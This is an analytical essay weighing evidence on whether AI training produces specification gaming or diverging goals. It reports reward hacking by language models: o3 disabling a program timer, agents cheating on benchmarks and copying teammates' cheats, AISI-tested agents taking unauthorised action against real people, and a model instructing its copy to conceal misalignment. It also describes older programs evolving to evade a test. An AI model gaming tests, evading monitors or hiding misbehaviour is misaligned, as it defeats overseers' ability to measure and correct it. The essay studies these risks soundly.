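| Collectors could find about 60 clear cases by 2021 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.12 |
| Several designers closed a loophole and then met another | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.6 |

The last ratio would raise a credence of 0.2 to about 0.29. The rows describe the same experiments in different ways, so multiplying their ratios would count the same evidence more than once.

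### Were these just bugs?

A sceptic might say that these programs found ordinary bugs in crude simulators, which the designers then fixed. If real AI systems face nothing similar, we would expect the same reports whether or not the tendency claim is true.

In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software that would bring aircraft to a smooth stop on an aircraft carrier. He expected the search to be slow, but it found nearly perfect solutions almost at once. These applied so much force that the number was too large for the computer's memory and rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot, though a real landing with that much force would have been a disaster.

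Only 4 of the 14 entries from before 2008 clearly depend on a fault in a simulator or game engine. These are Feldt's aircraft, two of Sims's three creatures, and some video-game robots that wiggled up walls instead of walking around them. The simulated gravity was working properly when the tall creatures fell over, and neither the bicycle riding in circles nor Eurisko's false authorship required a faulty simulator.

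Krakovna and colleagues reply that even in the simulator cases, the underlying problem is a "failure of abstraction" rather than the bug, meaning that the designer made a false assumption about the world in which the program would act. In one of their examples, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Its designer had assumed that the simulated physics wouldn't allow this. They compare the mistake to designing a system for managing road traffic on the assumption that the routing software has no security holes. A program can exploit such an assumption even if the designers never stated it or thought of it.

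This is a good reason not to dismiss the simulator cases, but the traffic system is imaginary and the reply gives no rate. The reply also applies very widely, since one can attribute almost any engineering failure to a false assumption. Specification gaming differs from an ordinary malfunction in that a search makes the failure more likely. Suppose a bug gives free energy to one randomly designed creature in 10,000. A tester who tries 100 creatures has about a 1 percent chance of finding the bug. A search that tries 30,000 has a 95 percent chance, and the creature that exploits the bug will outscore the others and fill the population with its descendants. Sims thought it inevitable that evolving creatures would find any bug of this kind.

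Krakovna and colleagues expect the problem to grow as algorithms improve, because a better algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss. The early cases can't confirm this. More than half the dated entries in the table are from 2016 or later, but that could be because researchers were by then running more experiments and had a list to send their examples to.

The claim that designers fixed these problems has better support. Lehman and colleagues report that new fitness functions or restrictions eventually stopped all the GenProg tricks they describe, including programs that slept forever to avoid a limit on computing time. In *Designing Better Fitness Functions for Automated Program Repair*, Fast, Le Goues and colleagues call the simple test cases used until then "likely too simplistic" for larger programs, so the tool's makers knew about the weakness and were working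 on it. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims calls his cheating creatures bloopers and describes a video in which he shows them as outtakes.

Sometimes a correction removes a whole class of failures. For the bicycle, a designer can deduct a point for every metre the rider moves away from the goal, so that each lap earns nothing. In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues published the general rule. A designer gives every situation a value Φ, such as its closeness to the goal, and makes the extra reward for each step

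Φ(new situation) − Φ(old situation)

If later rewards are not discounted, the extra rewards around a closed loop always add up to zero, because the rider ends where it began. Such rewards don't change which behaviour is best overall. Yet 17 years later a boat was going in circles because its extra rewards did not have this form, so a failure can still occur when designers know how to prevent it.

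We also cannot learn from a list of known cases how often designers notice specification gaming. Krcah's scores looked like a great success until he watched the creatures. If he had read only the scores, he might have reported an improvement in jumping, and the case would not be on any list. Somebody noticed every failure in these collections, so it is not surprising that somebody usually fixed it. The catastrophe claim depends on failures that nobody notices in time, and these collections are poor evidence about those.

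### Collecting the stories

Between 2016 and 2020, researchers began to treat scattered laboratory anecdotes as examples of one phenomenon. Under the learning-of-entailment solution, the question is whether this was a discovery that could reasonably make someone more confident in the tendency claim.

Krakovna's list was ordinary new evidence for readers who had never heard the stories, though it had the usual selection problems. Researchers who had been telling the stories at conferences for years had little to learn from it. Lehman and colleagues compare the cases to stories about a genie who grants a wish too literally, and cite Campbell's and Goodhart's laws.

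These cases could most plausibly raise the credence of someone who already knew several of them but had explained each separately, as a quirk of a physics simulator or a badly written test. Suppose she already wondered whether capable AI systems would usually game their objectives, and then noticed that one explanation covers all the cases: a search favours whatever scores best, and the score doesn't fully match what the designer wanted. Noticing this could reasonably raise her credence that such systems would usually game their objectives, but merely learning a name for the pattern would not.

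As with the comparison between contraception and machine training, the rise should be small, because she could easily have found the pattern even if the tendency claim were false. Someone could probably collect 60 stories about lost luggage and describe a mechanism they share, even if airlines lose very few bags. She also must not count the pattern as an addition to the second row of the earlier table, because the chance of finding it depends largely on the same supply of stories.

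She would learn more by using the collection to test the rival explanation. If faulty simulators explained every case, there should be no cases without one. But Krakovna's table includes several from 2017 and 2018 in which a program learned from human judgements and the flaw lay in the judgements or in a model of them. In one, a robot hand moved between the camera and an object, and the human evaluator mistakenly thought it was grasping the object. In terms of Hartmann and Fitelson's conditions, she has learned that her hypothesis explains the cases and that one competitor doesn't adequately explain them. Learning both supports the hypothesis more than learning only the first. Other competitors remain, including the view that gaming is common in early experiments but designers usually correct it before anyone relies on the system.

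### High scores and goals

The early cases are strong evidence that a search can find behaviour its designer didn't intend. They are much weaker evidence about what the resulting program aims at. The bicycle program's circling, for example, doesn't show that it was pursuing points, because once training stopped it would probably have kept circling even if circles no longer earned any. To find out what it had learned to pursue, someone would have had to test it in new surroundings where circling was no longer what earned reward. Most of the early reports describe a program only in the setting where it learned, so they have a likelihood ratio close to 1 for goal divergence.

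One entry is closer to goal divergence than to proxy failure. In a 2015 study, Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved neural networks that had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. They changed which objects were edible in each generation, so the networks could not inherit the answers. Some high-scoring networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what they could sense. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so these networks succeeded by reversing whatever had happened last, eating one item and refusing the next.

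The reward was sound, since it favoured eating food and avoiding poison. The fault was an accidental pattern in the order of the training examples, much as with the cleaning robot that learned to head for doorways. If the order had changed, the networks would have kept alternating and eaten poison. The researchers solved the problem by presenting the items in random order. Krakovna and colleagues call this specification gaming because they count the choice of training environment as part of the specification. Such a tiny network hardly has aims, but the case shows that a sound reward can produce an unintended disposition. Krakovna's table lists it among the gaming cases but links to a separate list for *goal misgeneralisation*, a term for systems that competently pursue the wrong goal in new situations.

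The case that looks most like deception can also be explained without the programs having any aim. Charles Ofria, who studied self-copying programs, wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation appeared, he measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed constant for a while, then began to rise again. Ofria found that the programs had evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop copying when they received them. He made the inputs resemble normal conditions, but the programs then evolved to do the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time, so some of them passed the test. He finally succeeded by tracking each line of descent and removing any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

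Ofria's procedure explains why the programs seemed to play dead to escape him. He deleted the mutants that copied quickly during the test, so the only fast copiers to survive were those that happened to stop copying when they received the test's inputs. They didn't need to know what a test was or want to survive, just as a dark moth on a sooty tree doesn't have to want to hide from birds.

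## How much the three bodies of fact add together

Human evolution, gamed metrics and early specification gaming may each support the tendency claim, and the obvious way to combine their support is to multiply their likelihood ratios. If the ratios are 2, 1.5 and 3, their product is 9. A credence of 0.2, which is odds of 1 to 4, then rises to odds of 9 to 4, or a credence of about 0.69. None of the three is very strong evidence by itself, but together they seem to make an unlikely claim probable.

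### Conditional independence

This multiplication is often wrong. Once a person has taken one fact, E₁, into account, the ratio for a second fact, E₂, is

P(E₂ | H and E₁) / P(E₂ | not-H and E₁)

This equals the ordinary ratio for E₂ if, once she knows whether H is true, learning E₁ makes no difference to how likely E₂ is. Facts that meet this condition are *conditionally independent* given H and given not-H. They needn't be independent in the ordinary sense. The readings of two thermometers in a room rise and fall together, but someone who knows the true temperature may learn nothing about one thermometer's error from the other's.

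Schum and Martin, in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, apply this to evidence in court. Suppose two witnesses say that the defendant was at the scene of the crime. If the first is perfectly reliable, the second usually adds nothing, although her testimony would have been valuable by itself. Evidence can also be worth more in combination. One witness's testimony that she heard a shot from the window means more if another found the defendant's revolver beside the body in his apartment.

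The three bodies of fact partly overlap as evidence, so together they support the tendency claim less than three independent ones would. An economist who knows that hospitals game their targets will be less surprised to learn that programs game their objectives, whether or not the tendency claim is true.

### The cap from a shared generalisation

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that one mechanism explains examples from government, markets, machine learning, biology and the brain. They conclude that rewarding or selecting for an imperfect proxy in a complex system creates pressure that pushes the proxy away from the goal. In 1902, for instance, French officials in Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, and people began to leave tailless rats alive and to breed rats for their tails. The paper also treats the pleasure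 of sweetness as the brain's proxy for nutrition, and so groups a favourite example from human evolution with the rat bounty.

Let G be the stronger statement that optimising a proxy hard separates it from the goal. Suppose, for now, that all three bodies of fact bear on the tendency claim, H, only through G. Once a person knows whether G is true, they then make no further difference to her credence in H. If E stands for all the facts together,

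P(E|H) = P(G|H) × P(E|G) + P(not-G|H) × P(E|not-G)

and the same holds with not-H in place of H. Suppose P(G|H) is 0.95 and P(G|not-H) is 0.5. If we divide both equations by P(E|G) and write r for P(E|not-G)/P(E|G), the likelihood ratio for H is

(0.95 + 0.05r) / (0.5 + 0.5r)

This ratio rises as the facts support G more strongly and r gets smaller. Its maximum is 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, when r is 0 and the facts prove G. Odds of 1 to 4 then become 1.9 to 4, a credence of about 0.32. Further examples cannot raise the ratio above 1.9, because they can at most make her certain of G, and G could be true even if H is false.

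With these numbers, no single fact could have a ratio of 2 or 3 for H. A person who gave those ratios may have been judging how strongly the facts support G rather than H. If so, and if the facts are conditionally independent given G and given not-G, r is 1/9. The combined ratio for H is then about 1.72, and her credence reaches 0.30 instead of 0.69.

The mistake gets worse as the list of examples grows. In the next table, each fact has a ratio of 3 for G, which gives it a ratio of 1.45 for H when considered alone. The starting credence is 0.2.

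| Number of facts | Ratio from multiplying | Resulting credence | Correct ratio | Correct credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.45 | 0.27 | 1.45 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 3.05 | 0.43 | 1.84 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 41 | 0.91 | 1.90 | 0.32 |

Roche and Shogenji prove a related result in *Dwindling Confirmation*. If E supports G, G supports H, and E bears on H only through G, then E supports H less than it supports G, as long as neither step is a logical entailment. This holds on all thirteen measures of support they consider. For example, a report of a miracle supports the existence of God less than it supports the claim that the miracle happened. The theorem doesn't specify how much support is lost, but Schum and Martin's work on similar chains of reasoning shows that a chain can be no stronger than its weakest step, wherever that step is, and here the weak step is the one from G to H.

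The cap is P(G|H)/P(G|not-H), so it depends mostly on how likely G would be if the tendency claim were false. The cap would be 4.75 if P(G|not-H) were 0.2, but only about 1.06 if P(G|not-H) were 0.9. A weaker version of G gives a lower cap because it is more likely to be true whatever happens with AI. John and colleagues claim only that there is a pressure, which they say "does not guarantee failure". Someone could accept their whole article and still expect AI developers to control the pressure.

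A critic might instead explain each body of fact separately, with the genome bottleneck for human evolution, job security for gamed metrics and faulty simulators for the programs. A reply to *Problem of Old Evidence, the Paradox of Ignorance and Shapley Values* suggests that this may not be enough, because if the explanations are unrelated, it looks like a coincidence that every case turned out the same way, and the general statement should gain some credence. This would be a good argument for G if someone had picked the three processes before seeing how they turned out, but writers chose them because they had turned out that way. Even complete success would only make G certain, and the cap would still apply.

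### Facts that bear on the claim in another way

The cap applies to a fact if someone already certain of G would not change their credence in H after learning it. One more school that games its exam results is such a fact. The designers who closed one loophole and then encountered another are different, because their experience is evidence about whether developers can correct a bad proxy, which G leaves open.

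Schum and Martin call some testimony *ancillary*. A witness who says that visibility was good on the day of the crime provides no direct evidence of guilt, but she makes it reasonable to give more weight to what another witness saw. Similarly, a close resemblance between AI training and the earlier cases would make G a better guide to what AI systems will do, though it would not be another example of a proxy failing.

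The cap mostly doesn't apply to human evolution if we use it as evidence about goal divergence. People who understand inclusive fitness but don't pursue it are evidence about how aims form, and G doesn't cover that. But evolution's ratio then applies to a different claim, so we can't simply multiply it by 1.9.

Suppose a person has a credence of 0.2 in each of the tendency claims, one for proxy failure and one for goal divergence, and treats them as independent. Her credence that at least one is true is 0.36. A ratio of 1.9 raises her credence in the first claim to 0.32, and a ratio of 1.5 raises her credence in the second to 0.27, so her credence that at least one is true rises to about 0.51. Multiplying the ratios to get 2.85 and applying that to 0.36 would give 0.62. That is too high because much of the 0.36 covers cases where only one claim is true, and in those cases the evidence for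 the other is no more likely than if both were false.

### Evidence already in the prior

All these calculations start from a prior that excludes the facts. Someone whose credence already reflects the facts should not update on them again when a book about AI lists them.

People double-count evidence most easily when they defend a belief. In *One Argument Against An Army*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines a country that blames its neighbour for a series of meteor strikes. Someone objects that the neighbour has no space programme. The accusers repeat their three old pieces of evidence, decide that three arguments outweigh one, and become more confident. They do the same with the next objection.

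The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose a person's credence in the tendency claim is 0.5, and she meets two independent objections, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.5. Her credence should fall to 0.2. But if she answers each one by counting the gamed metrics again at a ratio of 3, she multiplies her odds by 1.5 each time and ends with a credence of 0.69. A sceptic makes the same mistake in the other direction if he answers every new example of misbehaviour by counting again how well most software works.

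To check whether she has already counted the facts, she can work backwards. Suppose her credence is 0.3 and she thinks the facts have a combined ratio of 1.9. Dividing her odds of 3 to 7 by 1.9 gives a credence of about 0.18. She can then ask whether 0.18 is what she would believe if she didn't know these facts. If it seems right, her credence already includes them. If she would have said 0.3 even without them, perhaps because she based her opinion on an argument that doesn't use them, she can still count them once.

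Often she won't be able to tell, because, as another reply to the forum post points out, a person may forget reading about a fact after it has changed her beliefs. Even someone who has never read about Napoleon may know the expression "his Waterloo", so he can't estimate the outcome of the battle as if he didn't know it. The reply suggests training a language model only on texts written before the battle and asking it for a forecast, though a further reply warns that it would be hard to keep out all the later information. This method might work for a particular targets scheme, but it would not work for human motives, since people who had those motives wrote all the texts.

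A person who can't tell whether she has already counted the facts should leave her credence where it is and update only on what is new to her, such as a detail of a case or a connection she hadn't noticed. She can also give a range, which in the example runs from 0.30 if she had already counted the facts fully to 0.45 if she hadn't counted them at all. A writer can avoid the problem by reporting only the likelihood ratio and telling readers to apply it to a prior that leaves the facts out.

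Judging the evidence one step at a time also helps. In Schum and Martin's experiments, people overvalued redundant testimony when they had to combine a lot of evidence in their heads, but not when they assessed each logical detail of the same evidence.

### Sharing the credit

When facts overlap, the order in which a person learns them does not affect her final credence, but it does affect how much each fact seems to contribute. The forum post suggests using the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the people who produced it. For evidence, a fact's share is the average amount it raises the credence across all possible orders of learning.

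The following table does this for the case where the three bodies of fact have ratios of 2, 1.5 and 3 for G and together raise the credence in H from 0.20 to 0.30. The figures are percentage points.

| Fact | Rise if learned first | Rise if learned last | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human evolution | 4.5 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Gamed metrics | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Specification gaming | 6.6 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
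| Total | 13.9 | 6.3 | 10.1 |

The three facts together produce a rise of 10.1 points. Measuring each fact's effect as if readers knew neither of the others gives a total of 13.9 points, while counting only what each adds to the other two gives 6.3. The Shapley values add up to the actual 10.1. They also give each fact some credit in the "E or F" case, where Skyrms's test gave no credit to either.

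The method doesn't make the total more reliable. It requires a credence for every combination of known and unknown facts, eight in this case, and each additional fact doubles the number. The person has only one of these credences, so every difficulty of the counterfactual solution remains. The shares also depend on how the evidence is divided. If a writer lists the same study twice, its combined share of the credit will usually go up, although the total stays the same.

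### Old facts on the other side

People have also long known that most tools and institutions more or less do their jobs. Thermostats keep rooms warm, and most schools whose pupils sit exams still teach them to read. These facts are as old as the failures, but people rarely collect examples of them.

John and colleagues describe several reasons why a proxy may keep working. Some signals in nature are impossible to fake because the quality they indicate directly causes them. Others remain informative even while everyone inflates them. In a University of Bonn interview about the article (2023), one of the researchers adds that a firm would not survive if bad performance indicators led it to make unusable products, and that managers stay attentive because they know this.

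Let C be the statement that people usually keep a measure close enough to its purpose for it to be worth using. C and G can both be true, because people may stop optimising in time or correct the measure. Suppose C has a probability of 0.5 if the tendency claim is true and 0.8 if it is false. If working tools and institutions have convinced someone of C, they have a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, against the claim. This is also a limit, so more examples of working tools would not lower it. If C is conditionally independent of the evidence for G, the total ratio is 1.72 × 0.625, or about 1.08, and a credence of 0.2 rises only to 0.21. Leaving out the successes would raise it to 0.30, so nearly all of that increase would come from the omission. These numbers are invented.

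There are good reasons to give the successes less weight than this. We mostly see firms that survived, so their metrics look more reliable than metrics in general. Markets also correct bad indicators partly by letting firms fail, which helps little if one failure could be a disaster. A thermostat doesn't search for new ways to raise its reading, so it is poor evidence about hard optimisation.

But anyone who excludes thermostats for this reason has to apply the same standard to the failures. Some of the successes also occurred under strong pressure. Waiting times in English hospitals apparently fell, and most Chicago teachers apparently did not change their pupils' answers. The dog breeders' success is also old evidence, and it counts against the tendency claim for goal divergence. A likelihood ratio for "what happened when people set targets" has to include both the patients who lost their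 sight and those who were treated sooner.

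## Whether tests on trained models replace the old evidence

Most of the old facts bear on advanced AI only through a comparison with an animal, a hospital or a small program. Researchers can now test large trained models directly, and the results may *screen off* these comparisons, much as the known frequencies of lung cancer screened off the explanation in Kinney's example. F screens off E from H if, once a person knows F, learning E makes no further difference to her credence in H:

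P(H | F and E) = P(H | F)

Suppose a buyer wants to know whether a used car has worn brakes. She has read that 30 percent of cars of this make have worn brakes at this age, compared with 10 percent of other cars. If a mechanic measures the brakes with an accurate gauge, the make no longer matters. If his gauge is wrong one time in ten, the make still matters a great deal after one reading of "worn", because her credence should be 0.79 for this make and 0.50 for any other. After three independent readings of "worn", the figures are 0.997 and 0.988, so the make hardly matters.

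A test on a trained model provides evidence only about that model. The old evidence from evolution, gamed metrics and early specification gaming still counts when assessing models that nobody has trained yet.

### The case for dropping the evolution analogy

Some critics think direct evidence has made the comparison with evolution obsolete. They liken using it now to estimating the casualties of a particular war from the average of all past wars, when plenty is known about the two armies. In their view, a broad analogy was a reasonable part of a guess about AI in 2005. Researchers can now see how trained systems behave on inputs unlike their training data, and the critics consider even poor evidence of this kind better than evidence about animals.

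A rough calculation supports them. Suppose again that someone spreads her credence evenly over every frequency of goal divergence. If she has examined no AI systems, human evolution, counted as a full case, raises the frequency she expects from 0.5 to 0.67. If she has already tested 20 AI systems and found serious divergence in 6, she expects 7/22, or 0.32, and adding human evolution as a twenty-first case raises this only to 0.35. However, 20 models from a few companies with similar methods may be worth far fewer than 20 independent cases, for the same reason that millions of species count as one case.

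Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the tests cover the wrong systems. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes their view that an AI people can safely test "is operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. They compare relying on such tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth. Kraus objects that they don't make clear why the two regimes should be so sharply divided. He suggests they may be assuming that machine intelligence will leap ahead past some threshold, as human intelligence did after our brains grew. Barnett and colleagues expect a long intermediate stage, in which AI systems are about as powerful as Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which can't take over the world. They think developers will be able to find and correct faults during that stage.

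If the AI systems people fear will differ sharply from today's models, tests on today's models don't make the evolution analogy entirely redundant, just as testing one car's brakes doesn't show how well the next model's will work. But a sharp difference weakens the analogy too. Today's models differ from the feared systems in ability, while humans differ from them both in ability and in how they were made. Anyone who discounts evidence from today's models because their abilities differ should also discount evidence from humans because they were made differently, unless the human case has some relevant feature that the models lack.

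### What testers have observed

Most of the new evidence concerns specification gaming by language models, which researchers usually call *reward hacking* or cheating. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, concentrates on OpenAI's o3 model in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, o3 had to write a fast program to do a calculation. It wrote code that found the correct answer inside the scoring system, returned it, and disabled the step needed to time the program properly.

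METR detected such behaviour in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on one set of tasks, HCAST. It was more than 43 times as common on another set, RE-Bench, which implies a rate of at least 30 percent. METR suggests this may be because o3 could see the whole scoring function in RE-Bench. Unlike the early collections of stories, these figures show how often the behaviour was detected out of a known total of runs, though each of METR's two detection methods missed cases that the other caught.

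Unlike the boat-race program of 2016, which had no representation of what a race was, o3 often seemed able to recognize what its users wanted. METR asked it ten times whether its plan for the fast program followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time, although on some other tasks it reliably answered "yes". On one task, instructions not to cheat made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences.

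METR also notes that a model receives no reward for its score in an evaluation, so the cheating is probably a habit o3 kept from training. In many runs of another task, o3 wrote code to read an answer file that didn't exist. The early reports mostly described programs in the setting where they learned, so they couldn't show a habit persisting after training. o3's cheating still isn't clear evidence of goal divergence. If its training rewarded similar tricks, o3 learned what the reward favoured, and the fault was in the reward.

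Later tests have found cheating in other models. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks models to break into simulated computer systems and find a hidden string of characters while following set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked sometimes broke the rules, for instance by searching the internet for solutions or attacking a system that wasn't the target. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI checked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

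The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, has built a test called CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports its results. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives figures from the security company Gray Swan, which ran 25 scenarios.

| Test | Model | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| METR's HCAST | o3 | 0.7% |
| AISI's cyber tasks | GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
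| CheatBench | Claude Opus 5.5 (lowest) | 11% |
| CheatBench | Grok (highest) | 78% |
| Gray Swan | GPT-6.2 Astra (lowest) | 0.8% |
| Gray Swan | Gemini 3.8 Flash (highest) | 62.8% |

How often a model cheats depends heavily on the test. Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate was 11 percent on CheatBench but 4.1 percent in Gray Swan's scenarios. None of these tests is a random sample of what people ask models to do, and some give a model unusual freedom.

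AISI sometimes gives models access to the open internet and disables some safety filters. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* says that some agents under test (models that can carry out a series of actions by themselves) had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Willison (2026) quotes the technical report, which counts 19 instances across 122 attempts at two tasks. All were unsuccessful, and AISI knows of no harm.

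A model that cheats on tests can also spoil the measurement meant to replace the analogy. METR (2026) tried to estimate the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

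### What experiments have found

Observed rates of cheating don't show what makes a model cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents built from six models. The agents worked in teams and could see a record of their teammates' submissions. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated.

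Rejecting the cheat did little to stop it spreading. Most agents copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34 percent cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected it. When agents were given a new problem and an empty record, 70 percent of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate was 44 percent for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2 percent for the others.

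These experiments are good evidence that exposure causes cheating, because Vaid controlled what each agent saw. They are weaker evidence of how common cheating is among AI systems, since 20,111 agents built from six models are more like six cases than 20,111. Language models also tend to continue whatever pattern is in front of them, so someone who thinks training usually instils the intended aims could have expected much of the copying. The 33 percent that cheated with nothing to copy are harder to explain this way.

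*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a training experiment that is more relevant to goal divergence. When models in the experiment began to learn reward hacking, they also did worse on separate tests of misalignment (behaviour at odds with what their makers intend). Models that never learned to hack showed no such change. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not decide which runs would discover a hack.

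During training, some models received prompts that presented hacking as acceptable, a method called *inoculation prompting*. They learned to hack but scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never hacked. A training score that rewards hacks therefore doesn't determine what else a model learns. This is direct evidence for the possibility claim about goal divergence. Because this evidence comes from training a language model, the genome bottleneck is no objection to it. The result also suggests that a simple change to training can prevent some of the harm.

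The researchers tried to get the same benefit by training a model on artificial documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then expressed this belief much more often than the original model did, even under hostile questioning and in debate, but the belief did not protect it from misalignment. So a model's statements about its values can be a poor guide to how it will generalise. Yudkowsky and Soares discount friendly behaviour for a similar reason, and we should discount a model's sinister statements in the same way.

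### Who expected these results

flyingpenguin's *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down*, a blog post, complains that METR is presenting an old failure as a novelty, since Wiener wrote about it in 1960. But Wiener gave no rate, so his warning fits 0.8 percent as well as 78 percent, and its success supports only the possibility claim.

Krakovna and colleagues made a more specific forecast in 2020, that specification gaming would become a bigger problem as algorithms improved. AISI found no clear trend between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat, and concludes that the details of training matter a great deal. The results from these five models therefore don't support the forecast as a claim about frequency. It may still be right about how intricate or damaging the cheating is, since o3's trick with the scoring system was well beyond what any program could do in 2016.

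Warnings about evasion have held up better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* suggested in 2022 that later systems might be capable of adversarial strategies. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that researchers had long discussed models evading their monitors, but that this was "mainly theoretical until recently". Incidents that OpenAI shared with METR include attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. People who thought training usually instils the intended aims had less reason to expect this. But the 2022 paper said only that such behaviour might happen, so its absence would have counted little against the paper.

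Neither side can claim the cheating as a success for its general theory. Yudkowsky and Soares list cheating by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, among the results they would expect from "alien drives", but their book came out after METR had reported such cases. Barnett and colleagues, writing in November 2025, regard reward hacking and flattery as among the most plausible future risks from AI because existing systems already show them, so they too were describing known behavior.

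Their claim that the faults are human-like can be partly tested. METR paid people to attempt its tasks and gave them a financial incentive to score well, yet it knows of only one person who cheated in the way the models do. METR adds that people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and that they did this on rare occasions. Anyone who thinks models cheat because they have absorbed human drives would have to explain why models do it so much more often than these people did. The theory that the drives are alien doesn't explain why some companies' models would have tamer drives than others. Yet models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places in Gray Swan's results, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Differences in what companies reward would explain both facts, whether the drives are human or alien.

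Barnett and colleagues also say that these faults are rare, referring to ordinary use, where millions of people talk to models every day and seldom encounter anything alarming. They credit this to companies noticing faults in released models and patching them in later versions. The high rates from CheatBench and Gray Swan don't refute this, since those tests are designed to find cheating, but they show that the faults aren't rare in every kind of work given to AI agents.

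### Low rates and low risk ratings

Developers and outside testers have often judged the current risk to be low. METR called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk improvement on earlier models when it assessed the risks of AI research being automated and of a model spreading without human control. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates its models "High" for cyber, biological and chemical capability, but below "High" for improving AI itself, and says that its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risks. METR agrees that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research.

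These ratings are evidence against an imminent catastrophe, but they provide little evidence about the tendency claim because they mostly measure what a model can do. METR says it focused on capability rather than alignment because it considers capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for now. A model with badly wrong aims could receive the same rating if it was too weak to pursue them effectively.

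Gray Swan's figure of 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra is more direct evidence against the tendency claim for proxy failure, because it suggests that a developer can make a very capable model that seldom games its tests. METR warned in 2025 that if developers punish a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model may stop cheating or may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses, and either could produce such a result. METR therefore thought developers should sometimes fix the faulty scoring function instead of penalising the model.

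In 2026, METR called the open misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. METR added that a model with far fewer visible faults might be more worrying. These claims are consistent, though together they can sound as if every result confirms the danger. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the probability of detecting little cheating is 0.9 if a model doesn't cheat, 0.9 if it hides its cheating, and 0.05 if it cheats openly.

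| | Credence before the test | After a low rate | After a high rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't cheat | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| It cheats and hides it | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| It cheats openly | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.93 |

As METR says, a low rate more than doubles the credence in hidden cheating, and a high rate nearly eliminates it. But a low rate also reduces the credence in cheating of either kind from 0.70 to 0.31. Anyone who cites a high rate as evidence of proxy failure must therefore accept a low rate as evidence against it, though they can still worry more than before about hidden cheating.

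AISI's results weaken METR's reassurance. The models AISI tested often didn't mention their cheating in their written reasoning, and when asked about it, they described it as wrong less than half the time. Also, a model that cheats openly on a test may not be open about everything else.

### How far the results should move anyone

A person who already expected these results should change her mind very little when they arrive. Suppose that in 2020 she had a credence of 0.2 in the tendency claim for proxy failure, and a credence of 0.9 that capable models would often game their tests. By Bayes' theorem, seeing them do so can raise her credence in the claim to at most 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. Her credence could have fallen by much more, possibly to zero, if the models had not often gamed their tests. Weighted by their probabilities, the likely small rise and the unlikely large fall average out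 to 0.2.

In general, a reader should give a probability of no more than 1/x to later evidence multiplying their credence by x. If METR's account of o3 raised a reader's credence from 0.01 to 0.2, they should have thought beforehand that the chance of so large an increase was no more than 1 in 20. If they had thought such behaviour quite likely, they failed to take that expectation into account when they settled on 0.01. They should now correct the mistake rather than keep a low number to look consistent.

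Someone can even reasonably expect to become more worried. Suppose she thinks very capable AI has a 0.8 probability of arriving, and a 0.1 probability of causing catastrophe if it does. Her overall probability of catastrophe is 0.08, and it will rise to 0.10 if the AI arrives as she expects, even though she thinks things will probably go well. But it shouldn't jump to 0.5 merely because progress has gone as she predicted.

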